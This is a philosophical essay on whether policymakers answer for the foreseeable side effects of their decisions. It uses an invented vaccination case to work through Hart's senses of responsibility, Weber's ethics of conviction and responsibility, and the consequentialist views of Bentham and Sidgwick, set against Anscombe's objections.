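# Whether Policymakers Are Responsible for Foreseeable Consequences Regardless of Their Intentions

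## What it means to be responsible for a policy's effects

Public decisions can do harm that policymakers did not aim at but expected, or ought to have expected. For example, trade sanctions can leave a foreign country's hospitals short of medicine, and a higher speed limit can cause some extra deaths on the road. Philosophers disagree about whether good intentions make a difference in such cases, partly because people use the word "responsible" in several senses. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its first use was political, in late eighteenth-century debates about governments that answer to the people.

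An invented case makes the senses of "responsible" easier to tell apart. In a population of one million, a disease will kill 400 people if the government does nothing. The health minister can order a vaccination programme. With the programme, 40 people will die of the disease and 10 others will die of a rare reaction to the vaccine that no test can predict. The minister knows these figures before she decides, but not who the ten will be. She orders the programme, and 50 people die instead of 400.

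Although the programme saved a great many people, the minister cannot truthfully tell the families of the ten who died that their relatives would have died anyway. If the disease threatens everyone equally, each of the ten had a 1 in 2,500 chance of dying from it without the programme, so the chance that all ten would have lived is more than 99%. Is the minister responsible for their deaths?

### Hart's four senses of "responsible"

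The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished the senses of "responsible" with a story about a sea captain, which Deborah Johnson quotes in full in her encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*. The captain had charge of the passengers and crew, got drunk every night, and lost the ship with everyone else aboard. He blamed the winter storms. Doctors judged him sane, and the courts found against him in criminal and civil proceedings. Hart could describe each of these facts using the word "responsible", with a different meaning each time.

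Causal responsibility means having brought about an effect or contributed to it. The minister's order is one cause of the ten vaccine deaths, along with the manufacturer's work and the nurses' injections, but it is not a cause of the forty deaths from the disease. Storms and viruses can also be causally responsible, so being responsible in this sense does not imply blame. *Being Responsible and Being a Victim of Circumstance* (Honoré 1998) points out that nobody can call a background circumstance to account.

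Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with an office. The minister's office covers the health of the whole population, so she has a role responsibility towards the forty as well as the ten, even though she caused only the ten deaths. Adams (2014), in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, argues that many roles make people responsible for outcomes and not just for trying. A captain has to get the ship to port, and parents have to see that their children eat. The equivalent for a minister is less clear, since no available policy would prevent all the deaths. Peter Cane (2016), in *Role Responsibility*, adds that public roles of this kind rest on authority and power rather than on physical or mental capacity. On his view, the minister is responsible for protecting the public because she has the power to decide whether to order a programme, while a passer-by with the same information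 and good sense is not.

Capacity responsibility is the ability to understand and control what one is doing. A court might have to ask whether the captain had this ability, but people normally assume that a minister does. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, describes a similar idea, "basic responsibility", as the ability to give an intelligible account of oneself in terms of reasons. The minister can give such an account because she has reasons for her order, good or bad. A man who compulsively returns to a locked door he has already checked twenty times has no reasons to offer for that trip.

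Liability responsibility is exposure to punishment, to a demand for compensation, or to moral blame. Whether policymakers are responsible for the ten deaths in this sense is not obvious. Cane thinks Hart combined several ideas in this sense, and he divides it into attribution, accountability and liability, which roughly mean tying the harm to someone, requiring that person to answer for it, and making that person bear the consequences.

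So the minister is causally responsible for the ten deaths but not the forty, she has role responsibilities towards all fifty people, and her liability is still an open question. Different people can also be responsible in different senses. Suppose she leaves office before the vaccine deaths come to light. Her successor caused none of them and had no duty to prevent them at the time, but he has to explain them to parliament.

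### Answering, blame and repair

"Liability" is too broad a term for what most people want to know about the minister. The narrower terms "answerability", "culpability" and "remedial responsibility" are more useful.

To be answerable for a decision is to be properly called on to explain and justify it and its effects. In *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), R. A. Duff, a philosopher of criminal law, uses an example to distinguish this from blame. Suppose a man tells you that he drove into your parked car and badly dented it. You would not blame him straight away, because it might not have been his fault, but you would expect him to explain, and you could fairly criticise him if he shrugged and walked off. He might have a good explanation, such as that he swerved to avoid a small boy, or that his steering failed although he had looked after his car conscientiously. If he can say only that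 he swerved to avoid a snail, or that he never had the steering checked, you may well blame him.

Duff argues that being answerable for a harm creates a presumption of blame, which a good enough answer can defeat. The driver who swerved for the boy still admits that the dent was his doing, whereas someone who says that somebody else was driving, or that an unforeseeable fit had knocked him unconscious, denies that he has anything to answer for. Duff also thinks that moral answerability does not require proof of fault. Someone who takes your umbrella by an honest mistake still owes you an account of why he took it.

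A good answer is either a justification or an excuse. Gardner defines a justification as the claim that one had undefeated reasons for what one did, so that it was right, all things considered. An excuse concedes that the action was not justified but claims that one had good reason to be in the state, such as fear or confusion, that led to it. Duff describes excuses a little more broadly, as showing that one was not at fault. Hart, in *Legal Responsibility and Excuses*, counts a mistake about the physical consequences of one's movements among the conditions that excuse people from punishment.

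The minister of the example has only one of these available. Philosophers usually make blame depend on control and knowledge, and she had both. She can't say that the deaths were an accident, or that nobody told her. If she has a defence, it is a justification, and the obvious one is that 350 fewer people died. An excuse would need a different story. Suppose that the vaccine had killed 1,000 people, and that she had relied on trial results which the manufacturer had forged well enough to deceive every regulator. Launching that programme was a disaster, but a reasonable mistake would excuse her. (Some philosophers would rather say that the evidence justified her decision. On either description she escapes blame, and on either she still has a thousand deaths to explain.)

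Gardner thinks it makes sense to demand an answer from someone even when nobody expects to blame them. He takes up a complaint by the philosopher J. R. Lucas that traditional accounts of responsibility, including Hart's, focus too much on blame, when in ordinary life people often ask "why did you do it?" because they want to understand. This seems right in the vaccine case, where a bereaved family might accept that the programme was the best policy available and still find it intolerable for the minister to refuse to discuss it.

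In *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, however, Duff argues that people are answerable for an expected side effect only when it counts as a reason against what they did. Someone who crosses a snowy lawn knows he will leave footprints, but it would be senseless to ask him to justify them unless there was some reason to keep the snow unmarked. Likewise, the minister can predict that 350 fewer deaths will mean less business for undertakers, but nobody will expect her to defend that.

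A person's role may also limit which foreseen effects he is responsible for. An examiner who fails a bad thesis may know that he is ending a student's career. He might say that he has nothing to justify, because the student's career is not an examiner's concern. Duff also discusses Ahlers, the German consul in Sunderland in 1914, who helped Germans of military age get home after war broke out, knowing that this would aid the German war effort. Ahlers insisted that he was only doing his legal duty as consul, and Duff thinks he could perhaps disclaim responsibility for that aid on this ground. Officials are often tempted to give this reply. Whether it works depends on what the office requires its holder to consider, and people can disagree about that even when they agree on what the official knew. The reply looks hopeless for the vaccine minister, because deaths from a vaccine are clearly a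 health minister's concern.

A person is culpable for a decision when she deserves blame for it because of a fault in her will, knowledge or care. Culpability requires more than answerability does. A minister would be culpable if she had chosen a dangerous vaccine over a safe one because her brother owned the factory, or if she had not read the trial report. Johnson lists three typical conditions for blame: the person had the relevant capacities, did something she was not supposed to do, and thereby caused the harm. In the vaccine case, the only difficult question is whether the minister did anything she was not supposed to do.

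To have remedial responsibility for a harm is to be the one who must repair it, whether or not one is to blame. In Honoré's examples, you should apologise and help someone up if you unavoidably trip him, and you should pay for a neighbour's window if your children break it, even if you brought them up well. The political philosopher David Miller has a theory of remedial responsibility for nations. As Brooks notes, it implies that a nation may have to help others in need without having caused their trouble or being morally responsible for it. Dzah, in a thesis on Miller's *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007), lists the six grounds that Miller would weigh together: causal responsibility, moral responsibility, outcome responsibility, capacity to help, community, and having benefited. Several of these also support compensating the families of the ten. The state caused the deaths,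 it has the money to compensate the families, and the rest of the population benefited from the programme. These three grounds apply even if the minister is not culpable, and the duty to pay may not be hers, since the money would come from the treasury.

### What the minister intended, foresaw and could have foreseen

An intended effect is one that the agent aims at, either as an end or as a means to an end. In the vaccine case, the minister intends the fall in deaths from the disease as her end and the spread of immunity as her means.

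A foreseen side effect is one that the agent expects but does not aim at in either way. Duff tests whether an agent intended an effect by asking whether the action would have failed without it. He applies this test to Barrett, who bombed a prison wall to free some Fenian (Irish republican) friends and killed twelve people living nearby. Barrett's plan would have gone just as well if nobody had died, so he did not intend the deaths, however certain of them he may have been. By the same test, the ten vaccine deaths are a foreseen side effect and the minister does not intend them, because her programme would have been more successful without them.

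The test determines only what she intended. A court convicted Barrett of murder, and Duff thinks that if Barrett was certain people would die, he was fully responsible for killing them. Duff would say that such a man kills "intentionally" although he does not intend to kill. Jeremy Bentham, the utilitarian philosopher, called expected side effects "obliquely" intentional and saw no crucial moral difference between them and the effects a person aims at. Because authors use these terms differently, one who says that an official "intended" some harm may mean only that she foresaw it.

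Duff also finds an asymmetry between good and bad side effects. A businessman who opens a factory in a poor town purely because labour is cheap earns no praise for the jobs he knew he would create, but he would have to answer for knowingly poisoning the river. Similarly, if a minister orders the vaccination programme only to win an election, the lives saved are at most a means to her end. She deserves little credit for them if she would have been just as happy with any other popular measure, but she must still answer for the ten deaths.

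Deciding how certain a foreseen effect has to be is complicated. Duff distinguishes effects that an agent fully expects from those she thinks more likely than not, and both from those she regards as a real but unlikely possibility. The vaccine deaths fit two of these descriptions at once. The minister is certain that ten people will die, but if everyone receives the vaccine, each person's risk is 1 in 100,000, so she can truthfully say that any particular citizen will almost certainly be fine. She can accurately be described as knowingly causing ten deaths in the population or as exposing each individual to a tiny risk, and the two descriptions can leave very different impressions of what she did.

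A foreseeable effect is one that a reasonable person in that office would have expected, whether or not the agent did. The ten deaths are both foreseen and foreseeable, but an effect can be foreseeable without being foreseen. Suppose the programme takes so many nurses from their ordinary work that children miss routine check-ups and some serious illnesses go undetected. The minister never thought of this, though any competent health minister would have. Whether people deserve blame for what they failed to think of is the problem of negligence. Greenberg reports in *What Does It Say About Me?* that Hart based the case for blame on the agent's capacity to do what the law requires.

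An effect is unforeseeable if a reasonable person in the minister's position would not have expected it. Suppose that fifteen years after her order, chemists invent a heart drug that turns out to be dangerous for people who had the vaccine. Her order is still one of the causes of that harm, but she could hardly have taken it into account.

### Three questions in one

Are policymakers responsible for foreseeable consequences regardless of their intentions? With these distinctions in hand, that is too many questions at once. Gerald Dworkin (1987), in *Intention, Foreseeability, and Responsibility*, notices a similar looseness in debates about intention and foresight, where the difference between the two may bear on right and wrong, or on good and bad, or on praise and blame. For public decisions it helps to ask separately:

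1. Do the official's intentions bear on whether the policy is permissible, that is, on whether she may adopt it at all?
2. Do they bear on whether she must answer for its effects?
3. Do they bear on whether she is to blame?

One can say yes to one of these and no to another. Suppose a second minister, in a neighbouring country with the same figures, orders the same programme because she hates a minority in whom the fatal reaction is most common and hopes it will kill some of them. The same numbers of people live and die. Nearly everyone will think worse of her than of her well-meaning colleague, and she surely owes the public an explanation of the ten deaths at least as much as her colleague does. But was it wrong for her to order the programme? One might say that she did a permissible thing for a vile reason, and that letting 400 people die would have been worse. Or one might say that she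 committed a kind of murder, and that a minister who ordered the same programme with decent motives would have committed a different act.

The main philosophical accounts differ largely in which of these questions they answer. Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, are mostly talking about permissibility. So are defenders of double effect, the doctrine that it is sometimes permissible to cause, as a proportionate side effect, harm that it would be wrong to intend, and on this question the two camps do conflict. Max Weber, who contrasted acting on principle with acting as someone who must answer for the foreseeable results, was chiefly concerned with answerability. Writers on "dirty hands" hold that an official can do what is best overall and still do a real wrong, so they judge the person who chose a policy separately from the policy itself. One person can say that a minister's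 motives are irrelevant to whether a programme should go ahead, and another that they matter a great deal to what people should think of her, without the two disagreeing.

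## Weber on conviction and responsibility

In "Politics as a Vocation", a lecture to students in Munich on 28 January 1919, the German sociologist Max Weber distinguished the ethic of conviction, which is acting on principle, from the ethic of responsibility, which is acting as someone who must answer for the foreseeable results. He closed by arguing that a politician cannot do without the ethic of responsibility.

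Weber gave the lecture in the middle of a revolution. According to History Today's *World Wide Weber*, an armistice had ended the fighting in November, revolutionaries had overthrown the Bavarian monarchy, and Germans were quarrelling bitterly, sometimes violently, over who had started the war. The communist leaders Karl Liebknecht and Rosa Luxemburg had died two weeks before the lecture, after a failed uprising, and an assassin killed the Bavarian prime minister, Kurt Eisner, a month after it. Weber revised the text and greatly expanded parts of it for publication later in 1919, according to the critical edition, *Wissenschaft als Beruf 1917/1919 / Politik als Beruf 1919* (Weber 1992). The standard English translation, *Politics as a Vocation* (Weber 1946), uses "ethic of ultimate ends" for what most writers now call the "ethic of conviction".

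Weber does not apply one standard to everybody who works for a government. A civil servant who thinks an order wrong should object to it, and if his superiors insist, he should carry it out as conscientiously as if he agreed. A political leader has a personal responsibility that he cannot refuse or pass on to anyone else. So a doctor in the health ministry who had warned against the vaccination programme could say that the decision was the minister's, but the minister could not say that it was her advisers'. (Without some limit, this would excuse officials who carry out atrocities under orders, which few people would now accept.)

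### From force to foreseeable results

Weber starts by defining a state as a community that successfully claims a monopoly of legitimate physical force within a territory. Anyone who acts through the state therefore relies on force, however gentle their aim. A quarantine, for example, works partly because the police can enforce it. Since politics depends on force, Weber doubts that the same commandments could govern it and, say, marriage or business. When admirers of the revolutionaries replied that noble intentions set the revolutionaries apart from the old militarists, Weber answered that their adversaries claimed noble intentions just as sincerely.

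Weber then considers the Sermon on the Mount, an ethic that allows no exceptions. He respects it in people who live by all of it, as St Francis did. A politician can't live by it, because one who does not resist evil by force is "responsible for the evil winning out". On this view, politicians answer for what they let happen as well as for what they do. A health minister who refused to order the vaccination programme because she did not want ten deaths on her conscience would answer for the 360 deaths from the disease that she could have prevented.

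Another of Weber's examples was a controversy in Munich at the time. The blog post *Participant Observation at Its Best* (2016) mentions that Eisner's government was releasing documents from the Bavarian archives that bore on Germany's guilt for the war. People who thought truthfulness an unconditional duty wanted to publish everything, especially whatever incriminated their own country. Weber expected one-sided publication to produce one-sided confessions, which others would abuse, and to stir up so much passion that the truth would be harder to see. He preferred a methodical investigation of all sides by non-partisans. Part of his complaint is that people who tell the truth without regard to the results may end up obscuring it. But this was a prediction, and Weber, who also feared lasting damage to Germany, was hardly neutral. Someone who expected openness to win the victors' trust could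 have followed the ethic of responsibility and published everything.

The main illustration of conviction is a syndicalist, that is, a revolutionary trade unionist. You can prove to him that his action will strengthen the reactionaries, increase the oppression of his class and hold back its rise, and it will make no impression on him. If things go badly he blames the world, or other people's stupidity, or God for making them stupid. What he does feel answerable for is keeping alive the flame of protest against an unjust social order. He acts to set an example, and success is beside the point. (Kant, too, denied that the bad results of doing one's strict duty count against the person who does it, though he was no syndicalist.)

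Someone who follows the ethic of responsibility attributes the foreseeable results of his actions to himself, even when other people's faults contribute to them. Weber borrows the philosopher Fichte's remark that one has no right to assume that people are good. Suppose the vaccine is dangerous unless clinics keep it cold, and in every earlier campaign a few clinics were careless. The minister must not plan as if all the clinics will be careful and then blame the nurses when patients fall ill. The nurses may well be at fault, but she could foresee that some of them would make mistakes, so she has to answer for the illnesses too.

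Weber is slightly imprecise about what "foreseeable" covers. In one sentence he holds the politician accountable for the foreseeable results, and in another for results so far as the politician was able to foresee them, which might excuse a less able minister who missed what a competent one would have seen. According to Pellizzoni (2018), in *Responsibility and ultimate ends in the age of the unforeseeable*, the political theorist Nick O'Donovan takes Weber to mean actual outcomes, including those the politician failed to foresee, if they were foreseeable. That seems the better reading, since Weber demands that politicians train themselves to look hard at reality.

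Weber thinks that good ends often require dubious or dangerous means, and that bad side effects are possible or even probable. During the First World War, he says, the revolutionary socialists of the Zimmerwald faction preferred a few more years of war followed by a revolution to immediate peace without one. Yet any trained socialist would have admitted that the revolution could produce only another bourgeois economy, without its feudal remnants. Weber thinks that even a convinced socialist might refuse to prolong the war for so small a change.

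Logically, a person of pure conviction should reject every morally dangerous means. Weber observes that in practice, people who have just preached love against violence soon call for one last violent deed that will end all violence. German officers had told their troops much the same before every offensive. Weber's colleague F. W. Förster tried to avoid this difficulty by arguing that only good comes from good and only evil from evil. Weber replied that history and everyday experience show the opposite, and that anyone who cannot see this is a political infant.

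Weber also explains why a leader's intentions have so little effect on what happens. A leader who wants to establish justice by force needs followers and has to reward them. Some of the rewards are psychological, such as the satisfaction of hatred and revenge, and others are power and spoils. The result therefore depends more on his followers' motives than on his own. This weakens a defence based on good intentions, because much of the harm is predictable. The leader may not want looting and denunciations, but he has recruited people who joined for them.

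### Conviction is not irresponsibility

Politicians have helped to spread a cruder version of the contrast. De Villiers (2018), in *Revisiting Max Weber's Ethic of Responsibility*, notes that some accuse their opponents of an ethic of conviction and credit themselves with an ethic of responsibility, and cites the former West German chancellor Helmut Schmidt as a clear example. But Weber says outright that conviction is not "identical with irresponsibility", and that responsibility is not the same as unprincipled opportunism. He thinks a politician must serve some cause, and that without one even the greatest successes are worthless. He does not admire the "power politician", who wants power for its own sake.

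Weber guesses that nine in ten people who adopt absolute principles are windbags who don't realise what they are taking on, and he scorns only these. The Bavarian Academy of Sciences and Humanities records that in the summer of 1919 he testified at two treason trials in favour of Ernst Toller and Otto Neurath, who had both been active in the short-lived Bavarian council republic. Still, he thinks that conviction politicians accept responsibility for the purity of their cause but disclaim it for the consequences, and that this can discredit their goals for generations.

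Weber thinks politicians need both ethics, although he first seems to make them choose one. He calls the two maxims irreconcilably opposed and says that nobody can bring them under one roof. Near the end, however, he describes a mature person who feels responsibility for the consequences "with heart and soul", and who at some point says "Here I stand; I can do no other", the words traditionally attributed to Martin Luther. Weber finds this immensely moving, and concludes that the two ethics are "not absolute contrasts but rather supplements" and that only someone who unites them can have a calling for politics.

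One way to make sense of this is to say that the maxims conflict as methods of deciding, while a single person can still feel the pull of both. Suppose that the minister could save most of the 400 by testing an untried vaccine on prisoners without their consent. She works out how many people will die if she refuses, refuses anyway, and tells the public that those deaths are a result of her decision. The syndicalist in her place would have blamed the virus. Weber's words could equally describe a minister who goes ahead with the tests, in anguish, because she thinks she must, and he does not say which of the two he has in mind. (Michael Walzer later criticised him for making such a politician a suffering hero.)

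### Is the ethic of responsibility consequentialism?

Because Weber defines the ethic of responsibility by results, many readers take it for a form of consequentialism. In de Villiers's survey, Lothar Waas equates Weber's contrast with the modern one between deontological ethics, which rests on duties, and consequentialism, and he denies that Weber preferred either side. Wolfgang Wieland finds a variant of utilitarianism in the lecture, and Peter Breiner finds a consequentialism suited to charismatic leaders. Other scholars think conviction belongs inside the ethic of responsibility. H. H. Bruun arrives at a "responsible ethic of conviction", and Wolfgang Schluchter sees an alternative to Kant's moral theory. De Villiers himself thinks Weber was describing how to choose ultimate values and make decisions responsibly, not offering another theory of which first-level moral principles are correct.

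Weber's lecture is hard to read as consequentialist for two reasons. First, consequentialists need a way to rank outcomes, and Weber says that the choice of a cause is a matter of faith. This is not decisive, since a politician could choose a cause by faith and then pursue it by calculation. The second and more serious difficulty is that Weber says no ethics in the world can establish when, or how far, a good end justifies dangerous means. A consequentialist thinks her ethics can establish this, because it holds that the end justifies the means when the expected results are better than those of any alternative. In the vaccine case, she compares the two death tolls and concludes that the minister should order the programme. Weber would want the minister to face both death tolls and answer for whichever she chose, but he has no formula for the choice, and he honours people who sometimes refuse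 to act on such a calculation.

So the consequentialist reading is probably wrong. The ethic of responsibility determines what a politician must answer for, but leaves open much of what she should do. A utilitarian can follow it, and so can someone who believes that certain acts are always forbidden, as long as she accepts responsibility for the results of refusing to commit them.

### What politicians cannot calculate

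In *Max Weber and the Ethos of Politics beyond Calculation*, the political theorist Shalini Satkunanandan (2014) argues that the usual picture of Weber's politician gives calculation too large a role. In her reading, the politician weighs consequences but limits how much he relies on calculation. She finds three kinds of irresponsible leader in Weber (the moral absolutist, the bureaucrat and the power politician) and thinks each substitutes calculation for a broader attention to the world.

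Satkunanandan accuses the absolutist of calculating what he owes, even though he ignores consequences. Her book *Extraordinary Responsibility* uses the name "calculable responsibility" for the view that one's responsibilities are a series of debts, which one can identify in advance, add up, balance against each other and pay off. Her first example is a man in Weber's lecture who stops loving a woman and tells himself that she was not worthy of him. He balances his debt by finding a fault in her to set against his own. A modern example is the traveller who buys carbon offsets for a flight and so never asks whether people should fly so much.

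The absolutist does something similar when he treats his principles as a complete list of what he owes. In *Weber* (2015), a chapter of the book, Satkunanandan uses this idea to explain why Weber groups Christian pacifists with violent revolutionaries. Both believe the world is morally rational, so both think they can know exactly what they are responsible for. On Satkunanandan's reading, Weber would also have doubts about a minister who announced that her programme had saved 350 lives on balance, paid each of the ten families a fixed sum, and considered the matter closed.

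Satkunanandan calls Weber's critique implicit and acknowledges that her discussion of the unfaithful lover goes beyond his explicit text. Pellizzoni objects that she stretches the word "calculation". He says that for Weber, calculating means weighing ends, means and side effects, which the absolutist fails to do. He is right about Weber's usual vocabulary, but this does not refute her, because a person can refuse to forecast results and still keep a strict account of debts. A bigger problem for her is that Weber himself holds the politician answerable only for results that are foreseeable. In her favour, Weber also holds the politician responsible for what he himself may become through dealing with force, which nobody could enter in a ledger.

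Pellizzoni, a sociologist, thinks that the two ethics differ mainly in how their followers deal with the unforeseeable. People can follow the ethic of responsibility only where they have reliable forecasts. Where they have none, acting on principle may be the only rational thing to do. Shoppers who boycott sweatshops, for instance, can't tell whether they will improve working conditions or close the factory and cost the workers their jobs. Pellizzoni believes that such cases are becoming more common, as scientists release modified crops into open environments and propose to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. (Hans Jonas, who also worried about technology with unpredictable effects, reused Weber's phrase for an ethics of his own.)

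This is a doubtful interpretation of Weber, because the syndicalist has been shown what will happen and is unmoved. Pellizzoni is more convincing when he warns that people can use the unforeseeable as an excuse. Product liability law already excuses producers for some unforeseeable defects, and the more complex a technology is, the more of its effects its makers can claim nobody could have foreseen. A leader who wants to avoid answering for harm can therefore still endorse the ethic of responsibility and say that this particular harm was unforeseeable.

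### Two objections

Weber admits that he cannot tell anyone when to follow which ethic, so he cannot tell a politician when to stop weighing consequences and take a stand. Suppose two ministers with the same figures consider the tests on prisoners. One goes ahead and the other refuses, and both take responsibility for the results as seriously as Weber could wish. He seems bound to admire them equally, though they cannot both be right.

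The best reply, which draws on Satkunanandan's idea, is that a rule would let a minister avoid answering for her decision. If Weber had said that a minister may experiment on prisoners to save more than a thousand lives, for example, a minister could say that the figure was 1,100 and that she had nothing further to explain. Satkunanandan would keep such figures, which help people notice what they are neglecting and share burdens fairly, but she does not want them to settle the decision.

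This is a good reason to doubt that any rule could cover every case, but it doesn't show that there should be no rules. Judges follow rules and still have to explain their decisions, and a minister who obeys a ban on experiments without consent can still answer for the deaths that result from obeying it. So the objection succeeds against anyone who looks to Weber to learn which policies are permissible, but it weakens his claim about what politicians must answer for much less.

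The other objection is that almost any leader can claim to be the responsible one. The officers who promised that each offensive would be the last presumably thought of themselves as realists. Most of the qualities Weber looks for, such as passion, a sense of proportion and freedom from vanity, are also inner ones that voters cannot inspect. Devotion to a cause does not guarantee these qualities either. In *A Vocation Unto Death*, Barringer (2013) doubts that the kind of life of soldierly devotion she finds in Weber encourages any responsible accounting for the consequences of one's actions.

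In Weber's defence, his ethic of responsibility requires people to account for the foreseeable results of their actions, and others can check that account. A minister who claims to follow it should be willing to say beforehand what she expects to go wrong, and should not later blame the clinics for carelessness she knew about. The claim is easy to make, but if she predicted ten deaths and the vaccine kills 500, she has to show why a competent minister would have made the same prediction.

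That requires someone other than the minister to do the checking. Weber saw this with the war documents, which he wanted non-partisans to investigate because he did not trust one-sided confessions. But he proposes no such check on the mature politician he admires at the end of the lecture, who only has to feel his responsibility deeply. A minister could feel it in private and never explain anything to the ten families.

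## The consequentialist view that foreseen harm counts in full

Weber gave the vaccination minister no formula for deciding what to do. Consequentialists offer her one, and it makes no mention of her intentions. They argue as follows:

1. A policy is permissible if its expected results are at least as good as those of every alternative, and impermissible if they are not.
2. A death makes the results worse by the same amount whether someone aimed at it or only foresaw it.
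3. Therefore, whether a policymaker aimed at a death or only foresaw it makes no difference to whether her policy is permissible.

The expected number of deaths under a policy is the sum of the deaths in each possible outcome, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. In the original example the minister knew the totals, so she only had to compare 50 deaths with 400. If she instead sees a 10% chance of a hidden manufacturing fault that would bring the total to 1,000 deaths, the expected number with the programme is (0.9 × 50) + (0.1 × 1,000) = 145. This is still far below 400, so she should order the programme, and she should cancel it only if the probability of a fault is above about 37%.

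In this calculation, ten deaths from the vaccine count as much as ten deaths from the disease. The minister can't discount the vaccine deaths on the grounds that she didn't want them, and she doesn't have to give them extra weight for having caused them.

Counting deaths is only the simplest way to compare results. If the ten people who die from the vaccine are infants who would each have lived another 80 years, and the 360 people it saves are old and gain only two years each, the programme loses 800 years of life and saves 720. A consequentialist who counts years would then oppose it, whatever the minister intended.

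Someone could try to make intentions count by rejecting premise 2 and saying that a murder is a worse event than an accident. But officials would then have to add up murders like any other harm, and it could be right to commit one murder to prevent two. People who think that murder is always wrong cannot accept this, so they have to reject premise 1.

### Bentham and Sidgwick on side effects

Bentham distinguished direct from "oblique" intention in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He called a consequence directly intentional if the prospect of producing it was one of the causes that led the person to act. He called it obliquely intentional if the person foresaw that it was likely, but that prospect was not one of the causes.

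His example is the death of William II of England, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel shot on a stag hunt. If Tyrrel never thought of hitting the king, the killing was unintentional. If he aimed at the stag but saw that he was as likely to hit the king, and shot anyway, it was obliquely intentional. If he killed the king out of sheer hatred, it was directly and "ultimately" intentional. If he killed him to rob the body, it was directly but only "mediately" intentional. In these terms, the vaccination minister obliquely intends the ten deaths.

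Bentham held that, strictly speaking, only pleasure and pain are good or bad in themselves, so these differences did not make an intention good or bad in itself. He thought people call an intention good or bad because of its consequences or the motive behind it.

Nearly a century later, Henry Sidgwick proposed in *The Methods of Ethics* that, for exact moral or legal discussion, "intention" should include all the consequences a person foresees as certain or probable. He argued that people cannot escape responsibility for a bad consequence they foresaw by pleading that they did not desire it, either for its own sake or as a means, because they chose it along with the results they did desire.

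Sidgwick separated intention in this wide sense from motive. A man who commits perjury to save his parent's life has a good motive but a wrong intention. Sidgwick also discussed Bentham's case of a man who prosecutes, out of malice, someone he believes to be guilty. Sidgwick thought that if prosecuting is clearly the man's duty, and nobody else can do it as well, it would be absurd to tell him to stop because he can't get rid of his malice. He can and should resist the urge to humiliate the defendant or take unfair advantage of him. But Sidgwick doubted that anyone could choose whether malice or duty moves him when both lead to exactly the same action.

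This is a good argument about the minister who orders the vaccination programme out of hatred for a minority. She should not send the oldest stock to the districts where members of that minority live. But she may be unable to follow an instruction to order the programme for a reason other than hatred, and if she responds by cancelling it, 350 more people will die.

Sidgwick's use of the word "intention" is harder to defend. Duff suggests it is more natural to say that the well-meaning minister intends to vaccinate the population *despite* the fact that ten people will die. This description still includes the deaths and makes her answerable for them, without suggesting that she was trying to cause them.

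### Anscombe's objection

In "Modern Moral Philosophy" (1958), the Catholic philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe called Sidgwick's definition obviously incorrect, but she was more worried about the claim it served. She coined the word "consequentialism" in this article. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret* (1998), she meant by it the view that whether a person intends something is irrelevant to whether he is responsible for it. (Most philosophers now use the word for the view that only results make actions right or wrong.)

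Anscombe imagined a man who has a duty to support a child. It would be bad of him to stop because he was tired of paying or wanted to put pressure on someone else. Now he must either do something disgraceful or go to prison, where he cannot support the child. If Sidgwick is right, he is just as responsible for the child's loss of support when it is a side effect of going to prison as when he withdraws it deliberately. He therefore has to weigh the disgraceful act against abandoning a child, and may well conclude that the disgraceful act is less bad. Anscombe argued that once he thinks this way, he has only consequences left to consider.

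The same reasoning can lead a government to kill. Suppose a foreign dictator owns the only stock of the vaccine and will hand it over if the minister's government executes an exile on a false charge. Fifty-one people will die if the government agrees, and 400 if it refuses. Anscombe held that it must refuse, because killing an innocent person as a means to an end is wrong whatever the consequences.

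Cavanaugh (2015), in *The Ethical Relevance of the Intended/Foreseen Distinction According to Anscombe*, explains why Anscombe thought that an absolute prohibition on murder depends on the difference between intending and foreseeing. If the minister is as much a killer for letting people die by refusing to have the exile executed as she would be for ordering the execution, she violates the prohibition whatever she does, so it cannot be upheld as absolute.

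Anscombe added that Sidgwick's view gives wrongdoers an easy excuse. If a person answers only for what he foresaw, he can do something disgraceful and, when it ends in disaster, say he did not foresee it. She held instead that people are responsible for the bad consequences of their bad actions and get no credit for the good consequences, but are not responsible for the bad consequences of their good actions.

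Her history is open to challenge. Cremaschi, in *Anscombe on Consequentialism and Absolute Prohibitions*, points out that Bentham had already taken the step she blamed Sidgwick for. Cremaschi also suggests that she was attacking an early edition of Sidgwick's book, which he later revised. That suggestion is less convincing, because the passage about responsibility for undesired consequences is also in the final edition.

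Consequentialists have a good answer to the charge about excuses. They can judge a policy by the results that the evidence made probable, whatever the policymaker foresaw. A minister who never reads the trial report then can't plead ignorance. Her decision not to read it was also a bad one, because ministers who don't read trial reports are likely to do more harm. Anscombe is right that Sidgwick's wording, which mentions only what the agent foresaw, excuses such a minister. But Anscombe's own principle seems to excuse too much. It implies that if ordering the vaccination programme was a good action, the minister who ordered it is not responsible for the ten deaths. That is plausible if "responsible" means culpable, but not if it means that she has to explain herself to the families.

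The charge about prohibitions is more serious. Consequentialists usually reply that firm rules have good results. A government that executes an innocent man to please a dictator can expect more demands of the same kind, and its citizens will have good reason to fear its courts. Officials are also bad at predicting the benefits of atrocities, and have wrongly thought them necessary before. So a consequentialist can support an absolute legal ban on executing innocent people.

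But suppose that the dictator is dying, that nobody else will ever learn of the bargain, and that he will certainly keep his word. No real minister could know all this, so the consequentialist's reply is a good defence of the law. If she did know it, though, premise 1 would require her to have the exile killed. Anscombe would say that this mistakes the reason for the prohibition, because the execution is wrong for what it does to the exile and would be just as wrong if governments were excellent forecasters.

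### Goodin on why the view suits officials

Cremaschi also notes that Sidgwick envisaged two versions of utilitarianism, with ordinary people following something close to common-sense morality while an elite calculated the consequences of each act. Critics called this "Government House" utilitarianism, after the residences of colonial governors. The political philosopher Robert Goodin (1995) adopted this insulting name for his own view in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*. He argued that the features that make utilitarianism a poor guide to private life make it a good guide for public officials.

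People often complain that utilitarianism is impersonal. A father who hesitated to rescue his daughter from a fire because two strangers were in the next room would strike most people as cold. But a health minister who moved her daughter to the front of the queue for a vaccine would be corrupt.

Officials also have to rely on averages, because they make rules for large numbers of people they will never meet. A doctor may know that a particular patient has a dangerous allergy, but a minister has no such knowledge and must choose one policy for everyone, so comparing totals seems a reasonable way to choose.

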